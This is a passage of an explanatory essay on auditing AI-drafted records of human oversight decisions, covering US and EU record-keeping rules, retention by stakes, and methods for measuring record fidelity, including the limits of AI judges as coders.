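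Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires less. Since May 2025, police reports and other law enforcement records written with generative AI must include a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have read and reviewed the text for accuracy. Agencies don't have to keep drafts, logs or reasons. A second bill, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made agencies publish their AI policies and disclose which safeguards they had switched on, such as a minimum amount of editing. It passed the Senate with no votes against but, according to FastDemocracy, died in the House in March 2026.

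The European Union's rules cover many more kinds of decision. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers (the companies that supply the systems) and deployers (the organisations that use them) must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the European Commission's text of Article 12 also requires the logs to identify the people who verified the results, but not to record why they accepted or rejected a match.

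Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand, disregard, override or stop them. Article 26, as the European Commission presents it, requires deployers to monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Neither article requires those people to write down their reasons. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart isn't evidence of oversight, and recommends records that name the reviewer, state their authority and say what should trigger an intervention.

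Article 86 comes closest to requiring deployers to record their reasons when a decision is made, but it only gives a right to an explanation afterwards. A person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An office would struggle to answer honestly if nobody had recorded why the caseworker decided as she did.

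An EU amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for systems used in areas such as employment, policing and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it require the human's reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 13663 | AI notice, signature, first draft, names of the user and the footage | No |
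| Utah, 2025 law | AI disclaimer and certification of review | No |
| EU, Article 12 | Automatic logs of events | No |
| EU, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system | No |
| EU, Article 26 | Competent overseers; logs kept for at least six months | No |
| EU, Article 86 | An explanation if an affected person asks | Not at the time of the decision |

If the caseworker worked in an EU country, the system that recommended stopping the benefit would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the tool that wrote up her reasons might not. Her office could therefore comply with the Act's logging rules by showing that the recommendation arrived at 10:02 and that she rejected it at 10:04, without keeping her recording or the first draft. The EDPS checklist covers more than the AI Act requires, since it includes recording and analysing every override.

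### What a person needs to contest a claim

The office isn't the only party that may need the audit trail. *From Weapons to Events* lists what someone needs in order to contest an AI-generated claim about police footage:

- the knowledge that AI generated the claim
- the footage and the exact stretch of it that the claim cites
- the model's version and the log of its output
- the system's error rates in the relevant conditions, such as a noisy recording

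An overall error rate can hide worse performance on noisy recordings. In the paper's test, the best system scored 68.3 out of 100 for detecting events in short recordings, but 49.7 in recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise. A protester challenging a report needs the score for noisy recordings. These numbers are rough because the test used only 27 recordings. The paper also didn't test whether people given all four items can successfully contest a claim.

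It also describes an imbalance of power, since the police hold the footage, the outputs and the logs, and defendants, witnesses and complainants see them only if the police disclose them. A benefits office has the same control over its records. An audit trail therefore doesn't help claimants much unless they know it exists and can ask for the relevant part.

When a record gives reasons for a decision, the office should also keep the decision-maker's own account of them. Footage can't settle whether a caseworker relied on a loan agreement. To check that, the claimant would need the part of the caseworker's account that covers the loan, and the office should be able to give him that part without releasing the rest.

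### Objections to keeping so much

Privacy is the most serious objection. The caseworker's one-minute recording reveals that a man was in hospital and that his sister gives him money, and it includes the caseworker's voice. A copy of every document she opened would reveal much more. The Regulatory Review suggests controlled access, redaction and structured summaries, provided that a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. For most cases, the office needs to keep only a list of document versions, not copies of the documents. It can also log who listens to a recording. Axon's evidence software now lets departments require users to give a reason before they open a file, which is a sensible precaution.

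California forbids vendors from selling or sharing information that police give them, but lets them use it to fix faults, reduce bias and improve the system. Offices elsewhere would have to put such limits in their vendor contracts.

Storage cost is a weaker objection when the account is spoken. A minute of compressed audio at ordinary quality takes up about half a megabyte, so 100,000 one-minute accounts would need about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Drafts and edits take up far less. Storage is a bigger concern for video. *From Weapons to Events* cites a year-long London trial in which 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of footage, as much time as about 730,000 one-minute accounts. Most offices will probably spend more on staff time than on storage, because someone has to answer requests for the material and remove other people's details from it.

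Axon's "disclosure headaches" are real, because a defence lawyer who gets the first draft can point to every mistake in it, including those the officer corrected. California's law reduces this risk by stating that a draft is not the officer's statement. The draft can also protect an officer by showing that the software introduced an error, although the officer is still responsible for signing the report. Likewise, the caseworker's recording could help her office correct a drafting error in court, where judges are wary of reasons supplied after the decision. Keeping evidence will sometimes hurt the office that keeps it, particularly when the decision was bad, but that is a poor reason for the public to accept fewer audits.

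The objection about candour is harder to answer. If the caseworker expects a lawyer to hear her recording, she may not admit that she has seen nothing in writing. The record would then be an accurate copy of a guarded account, and the audit trail would have made the evidence worse. An overseer with a prejudiced reason would have even more cause to hide it. No one seems to have directly tested how much recording changes what overseers say about their reasons.

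An office can reduce the loss of candour by keeping recordings out of routine performance reviews, telling staff exactly who may listen, and letting people who hate being recorded type a sentence instead. Managers can also avoid punishing staff for admitting ordinary doubt, which probably matters more than any rule about access. But the office shouldn't promise that nobody outside will ever hear a recording, because a court may order its release. Some loss of candour is still likely, and for minor decisions it may outweigh the benefit of keeping the audio.

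### Keeping more when more is at stake

An office doesn't need the same evidence for a reminder letter as for an eviction. The levels below are suggestions that an office would have to adjust to its own work and to any legal minimum.

| Stakes | Example | What to keep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: small and easy to reverse | Approving a reminder letter | One timestamped sentence in the decision-maker's own words, the first draft, the final record, the model's version and the sign-off | Until the deadline for a challenge passes; the final record may stay longer |
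| Medium: someone's income, home or job | The caseworker's decision on housing benefit | The recording and transcript, the first draft, the instructions, every edit, a list of documents opened, and the sign-off with its exact wording | As long as the final record |
| High: liberty, safety or lasting harm | Removing a child from home | Everything above, plus copies of the documents as they then appeared, a same-day interview, write-once storage and hashes held by an outside body | As long as the final record, and until any investigation or court case ends |

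How much evidence the office keeps should depend on what could happen to the person if the decision is wrong, not on whether the decision-maker agreed with the system. If it depended on agreement, the office would keep good evidence about overrides and almost none about approvals, although a careless approval can just as easily lead to a wrong decision, such as stopping someone's rent money.

People can't always tell in advance which decisions will matter. A note about a missed appointment can seem trivial until a colleague relies on it to stop a benefit. The safest approach is to capture the medium set for every decision where staff can manage it, then delete the extra material from low-stakes cases once the deadline for a challenge has passed. A complaint, appeal or investigation should stop the deletion automatically. The office should also log what it deletes, when, and under which rule,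 so that an auditor can tell whether a missing recording was deleted on schedule or disappeared soon after the claimant's lawyer wrote to the office.

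## How to audit a set of AI-drafted records

An auditor who has the recordings and first drafts can measure how faithful an office's records are. The basic method comes from Milne and colleagues, who compared police tapes with written statements. The auditor must add to this method to draw conclusions about records nobody checked and to separate the errors that matter from those that don't.

1. List every decision from the period, approvals as well as overrides, and draw records from the list at random. If a chosen record has no recording, keep it in the sample.
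2. Split the account into single details before reading the record, then split the record in the same way.
3. Go through the account and code each detail as consistent, distorted, contradicted or omitted. Then go through the record and code whatever is left as already known or as an intrusion.
4. Give a second person about a fifth of the records to code, without showing them the first person's codes.
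5. Grade each error for severity.
6. Report coverage, the support rate and the number of records with serious errors separately, and publish the coding instructions with them.

An auditor can also review records that drew complaints, but should report them separately because they are weak evidence about the rest. Coding the first draft as well as the final record takes longer but shows which errors the decision-maker corrected.

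### Splitting and coding

A detail is the smallest piece of the account that could be right or wrong by itself. The caseworker's sentence "He says they're a loan, and they probably are, but I haven't seen anything in writing" contains three details: what the claimant told her, how likely she thought it was, and what evidence she had. A coder who treated the sentence as one item would have to give the draft a single code even if it got one detail right and two wrong.

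"The main thing is the missed appointment" also counts as a detail, because it shows how much weight a reason had. A record that mentions the hospital stay as an afterthought distorts it. The police study had no detail types for doubts, rejected options or the weight of a reason, so an auditor of oversight records has to add them.

Coders should listen to the recording even if they have a transcript. *For the record*, a project on English police interviews (not the review of clinical voice technology with the same name), found few wording mistakes in official transcripts, but at least two affected important evidence. One transcript had "he met someone knew", and only the recording could settle whether he met someone he knew or someone new.

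Some cases need a rule before coding starts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 medical notes that three commercial AI tools had written from the same consultations. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the tools recorded the splint as fitted. Because the clinician did mention the splint, a careless coder might mark this detail as consistent. The sensible rule is to compare the record with the speaker's final position and code any option they dropped as dropped.

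Coders also need a rule for facts that are missing from their proper place but appear elsewhere. In a sample of 40 suspected omissions that reviewers in that audit rejected, ten were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere. For an oversight record, it seems fair to credit the fact wherever it appears and to code its weight separately.

The strictness of the reviewers' instructions can affect an audit's results more than anything else. Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer 1,295 suspected errors. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any that it could defensibly reject. The same model upheld 79.0% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, and 96.5% of the notes then had at least one confirmed error. The reviewers in the main audit, who used the strict instruction, had found errors in 27.8% of those notes. An office could therefore greatly reduce its published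 error rate by rewording its instructions, without improving any records. Results from different years or offices are comparable only if the coders followed the same instructions.

The second coder shows whether other people can apply those instructions. The auditor should compare the two sets of codes detail by detail, since equal totals can conceal disagreements. Even then, two people who mark most details as consistent will often agree by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

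κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each coder marks 80% of details as consistent and 20% as errors. They would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When kappa is low, the coders should discuss the cases they disagreed on, rewrite the instructions and code the sample again.

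### Coverage and support rate

*Coverage* is the share of the account's details that the record states correctly:

coverage = consistent ÷ (consistent + distorted + contradicted + omitted)

The *support rate* is the share of the record's details that the account, or facts already known, bear out:

support rate = (consistent + already known) ÷ all details in the record

Omissions lower only coverage, intrusions lower only the support rate, and distortions and contradictions lower both. The two rates can differ widely, as they do in three of the police statements, none of which contained a contradiction. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

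| Statement | Consistent | Already known | Distorted | Intrusions | Omitted | Coverage | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 56 | 62% | 96% |
| 13 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 43 | 21% | 55% |
| 15 | 347 | 20 | 12 | 105 | 28 | 90% | 76% |

Statement 13 is a poor record by both measures. The witness gave 75 details that the officer should have recorded (16 + 16 + 43), and 16 of them appear correctly in the statement. Of the 40 details the statement contains, 22 have support.

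Statement 15 is more misleading. It captured 347 of the witness's 387 details, the second-best coverage of the 15 statements. But it contains 484 details, and the witness never said 105 of them, so it ranks only thirteenth on support. Statement 3 has the opposite problem, since a reader can trust nearly everything in it but will miss more than a third of what the witness said. Averaging coverage and support would hide this difference, because the result is 79% for statement 3 and 83% for statement 15. An office with many statements like number 3 needs its software to leave less out, while one with many like number 15 needs to find out where the extra material comes from.

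### Why the errors need severity grades

Suppose the same caseworker overrules the system on another claim, where it recommended cutting a woman's benefit because her earnings had risen. The caseworker's account contains ten details, and the record gets seven of them right.

| What she said | What the record says | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "I wasn't sure the income figure was current" | "The figure was out of date" | Distortion |
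| "I nearly agreed with the system" | Nothing | Omission |
| "I had not opened the second file" | Nothing | Omission |
| Nothing about the guidance | "I considered the guidance in full" | Intrusion |

Coverage is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The record contains nine details (seven correct, one distorted and one added), so the support rate is 7 out of 9, or 78%. Those figures are a little worse than the totals for the police statements. An auditor with a target of, say, 65% would pass the record.

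The errors in this record hide what an auditor wants to know. According to the record, the caseworker caught the system using old data and had read all the guidance, but in her recorded account she was unsure about the data, nearly made the opposite decision, and hadn't opened a file that might have settled the question. A supervisor who heard the recording would probably ask her to open the file, while one who read only the record would have no reason to.

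Another draft could get the same scores with errors that wouldn't require anyone to reopen the case. It might give the wrong weekday for a phone call, leave out the claimant's job title and street name, and add that the caseworker was at her desk.

Fox and colleagues grade errors in medical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral, depending on whether an error could change a patient's care, merely makes the record worse, or has no plausible consequence. With small changes, the grades suit an oversight record:

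| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could change the decision, or a reader's view of how the person made it | Leaving out the unopened file |
| Supporting | Makes the reasons harder to follow or check, without changing that view | Leaving out who took the daughter's phone call |
| Peripheral | Has no plausible consequence | The wrong weekday |

The unopened file, the invented reading of the guidance and the false certainty about the income figure are critical. "I nearly agreed with the system" is probably critical too, because close calls are the decisions most worth reviewing, but a grader might reasonably call it supporting.

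Written criteria make such disagreements less common. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same researchers, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), asked two AI models to grade the importance of facts in medical consultations. Without written criteria, the models' agreement (kappa) was 0.18, barely better than chance. Two models using written criteria reached 0.66, but they were a different pair grading a larger set of facts, so the criteria may not explain the whole improvement. When graders disagreed, the researchers took the lower grade, which is cautious for a research benchmark. An office looking for serious errors should ask a third person instead.

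Severity grades can also catch problems that the two rates miss. *For the record* describes a police interview in which a suspect who claimed to have no memory of the act said that, if there was enough evidence, they would put their hands up and say "yeah I've done it". The transcriber put those last words in a separate box with a time beside them. Every word was correct, so both rates would be 100%, but a hurried reader would see a confession. Coders should therefore also read the record once as a whole and note anything that would mislead, even if every detail passes.

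### How many records to check

Suppose an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen records and finds no critical errors. If a share *p* of the office's records contain a critical error, the chance of drawing *n* clean records is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean sample would be less than 5%.

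| Records checked, all clean | The true rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Small samples can be weaker evidence than they seem. In an office that makes 20,000 decisions a year, finding no critical errors in 100 records is compatible with up to 600 records containing one. In *One note in three*, a clinician not otherwise involved in the study checked 12 of the errors that the AI reviewers had confirmed and agreed with all of them. Fox and colleagues calculated that the true agreement rate could still be as low as 75.8%.

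If the auditor finds one critical error, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, or 1.6% for 300 records. The auditor should report this higher bound and not explain the error away to count the sample as clean.

The formula also optimistically assumes that the auditor notices every critical error. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If coders catch a share *s* of critical errors, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*s* × *n*). If *s* is one third and coders find no critical errors in 300 records, the upper bound on the true rate is 3%, not 1%. Coders who check a recording detail by detail should do much better than doctors skimming messages, but to measure *s*, an office has to add errors to copies of some records and count how many its coders catch.

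A bound for the whole office doesn't apply to each team. If only 30 of the 300 records come from one team, that team's error rate could be as high as 10%, even if the audit finds no errors. Records by the same caseworker also tend to resemble each other, so 300 records from five people give less information than 300 from a hundred people. Fox and colleagues allowed for a similar problem in their audit, where several notes came from the same consultation.

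The right number of records to check depends on the stakes. For reminder letters, 30 may be plenty. For decisions to remove children from their homes, even a 1% error rate is alarming, and an office that makes only a few hundred such decisions a year should consider checking all of them.

### Using AI judges as coders

If each record takes 20 minutes to code, which is a reasonable guess, 300 records take 100 hours. An AI judge can code them much faster, but an auditor should check its work against another coder's, as with any coder.

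LLM judges often agree with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies. The simple rate of agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%, in the 13 studies that reported it. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten that reported it. One study had 80% agreement but a kappa of only 0.59, so an office should ask its vendor for both. Judges tended to do better on narrow tasks, such as checking individual facts in a hospital summary, than on open-ended judgements about counselling.

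An overall agreement rate can hide a serious weakness in detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues made 495 pairs of medical notes that differed by one planted error, and tested whether eight designs of AI judge scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Planted error | Score across the eight designs |
|---|---|
| Added or altered content | 79–94% |
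| Omission | 50–63% |

The judges were good at spotting false statements but little better than chance at noticing omissions. Rewording the question and asking it several times didn't fix this. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. The best version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. It also used reasoning, which the eight simpler designs did not.

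So even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. A judge would probably do better with a one-minute account, which has far fewer facts to list than a medical consultation, but nobody seems to have tested this. In the income case, a typical judge might flag the sentence about the guidance and overlook the unopened file.

A judge's explanation may not give the real basis for its verdict either. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call this rationalisation bias. They gave five small open models pairs of summaries with the same content and attached false labels about which kind of system wrote each one. When they revealed the true labels, the judges changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time, although the texts hadn't changed. Extra length and a confident tone also influenced the judges, and having them assess the summaries against set criteria made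 this worse.

Requiring the judges to collect quotations first and score only from them cut the changes to 5–22%. The models were much weaker than current ones, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, but the remedy is easy to apply. An auditor can have the judge quote the relevant words from the account before it chooses a code. The auditor can also leave out who wrote the record and whether the decision-maker signed it, since the judge doesn't need to know either.

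Errors are harder to deal with when the AI judge has the same blind spot as the drafting model. A drafting model may add "I considered the guidance in full" because records of decisions often contain similar sentences, and a judge trained on similar text may not find it odd. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider.

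Zahraei and colleagues measured how models summarise claims they disagree with. They also had models label whether a document supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither, which is much like a judge's task. On this task, the faithfulness gap across 19 open-model checkpoints averaged 33 points for documents containing dangerous or prejudiced claims and 0.8 points for contested questions. A judge may therefore miss that a draft has softened a prejudiced remark, so a person should code any record whose account contains something offensive or rejects established guidance.

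Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and estimated that together they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula gives almost the same answer:

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Choosing a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the two tended to make mistakes in the same places.

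AI judges can still be useful. A judge that catches 37% of critical omissions and passes 1,000 records gives a bound of 3 ÷ (0.37 × 1,000), or about 0.8%, which is lower than a perfect human coder could get from 300 records. But that calculation works only if the errors the judge misses are no different from the ones it catches. If it always misses one kind, that kind could be common and the audit wouldn't detect it. People therefore need to code a random sample of all the records, including ones the judge passed, and the auditor should calculate the judge's detection rate for each type of error. If the office can't afford that, having people code 100 records properly is better than having a judge of unknown quality code all of them.

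### Warning signs across many records

Some problems are visible only when an auditor looks at hundreds of records together. Software can search for signs of these problems without any coding, but each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different people give nearly identical reasons | The software supplies the reasons, or staff copy them | The cases are alike and the same rule decides them |
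| The decision-maker signs within seconds | Nobody checked the draft | The record is two lines long, or she read it before the clock started |
| A decision-maker never edits a draft | She approves whatever appears | The drafts were right |
| The record cites a file that nobody opened | The software took the reason from the file | She read a paper copy, or a colleague read it to her |
| The record describes a step that couldn't have happened | The software filled in a standard section | She took the step on another day |

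The last sign comes from the medical audit, where two of the three products described physical examinations in their records of telephone consultations. A benefits office could search its phone-only cases for records that mention looking at original documents.

When many records give nearly identical reasons, the recordings usually show why. If ten caseworkers gave ten different accounts and every record contains "mitigating circumstances were identified", the drafting software caused the repetition. If the accounts match almost word for word, the auditor should ask whether staff are reading from a script or have learned which phrases get a decision approved.

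The more often drafts are wrong, the more suspicious it is that someone never edits them. The main audit can estimate how often that is. Suppose 30% of first drafts contain an error worth correcting, and a caseworker has signed 20 in a row without a change. The chance that all 20 were right is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. If only 5% of drafts contain such an error, the chance is 36%, and the lack of edits is unremarkable. A lack of edits therefore becomes less informative as an office's drafting software improves.

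Sign-off times are easier to interpret when the sign-off describes the check. If a caseworker signs that she compared a draft with a one-minute recording, but spent only five seconds on it, an auditor has reason to ask her for an explanation.

The auditor should use these signs to choose which records to examine, and keep those records separate from the random sample. Treating the signs as proof of misconduct would be unfair and would teach people to evade them.

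### When nobody kept the account

Some records in the sample will have no recording or note to compare them with, so an auditor can't calculate their coverage or support rate. The right code for these records is "fidelity unknown". Counting them as clean would reward the office for keeping no evidence, and leaving them out would hide that the evidence is missing.

Suppose 40 of 300 sampled records have no account and the other 260 contain no critical errors. The auditor can say that up to about 1.2% of the office's records with an account may contain a critical error, and that the fidelity of about 13% of all its records is unknown. If people tend not to leave an account when they have barely looked at a case, the records without one may be the office's worst. An auditor who finds that most of the sample has no account should report that as the main result and leave out the percentages.

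The auditor can still check parts of these records. Logs may show that nobody opened a cited file, the file may contradict a stated fact, and the first draft, if it survives, will show whether the decision-maker changed anything. These checks can prove some statements false, but they can't show that the recorded reasons were the decision-maker's own.

A colleague's note of the decision can't substitute for the missing account. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes written by clinicians, of the kind researchers use as a standard for judging AI notes, with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages in the two collections they used were 10.7 and 7.1 per note.

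Before the decision-maker sees the record again, the auditor can ask her what she remembers, but should date her answer and label it as a later recollection.

If the decision still affects someone, a caseworker can decide the claim again from the beginning and record an account this time. The old record stays on file with a note that no account supports it. Deciding claims again takes time, so an office with hundreds of such records should start with the decisions that would do the most harm if they were wrong.
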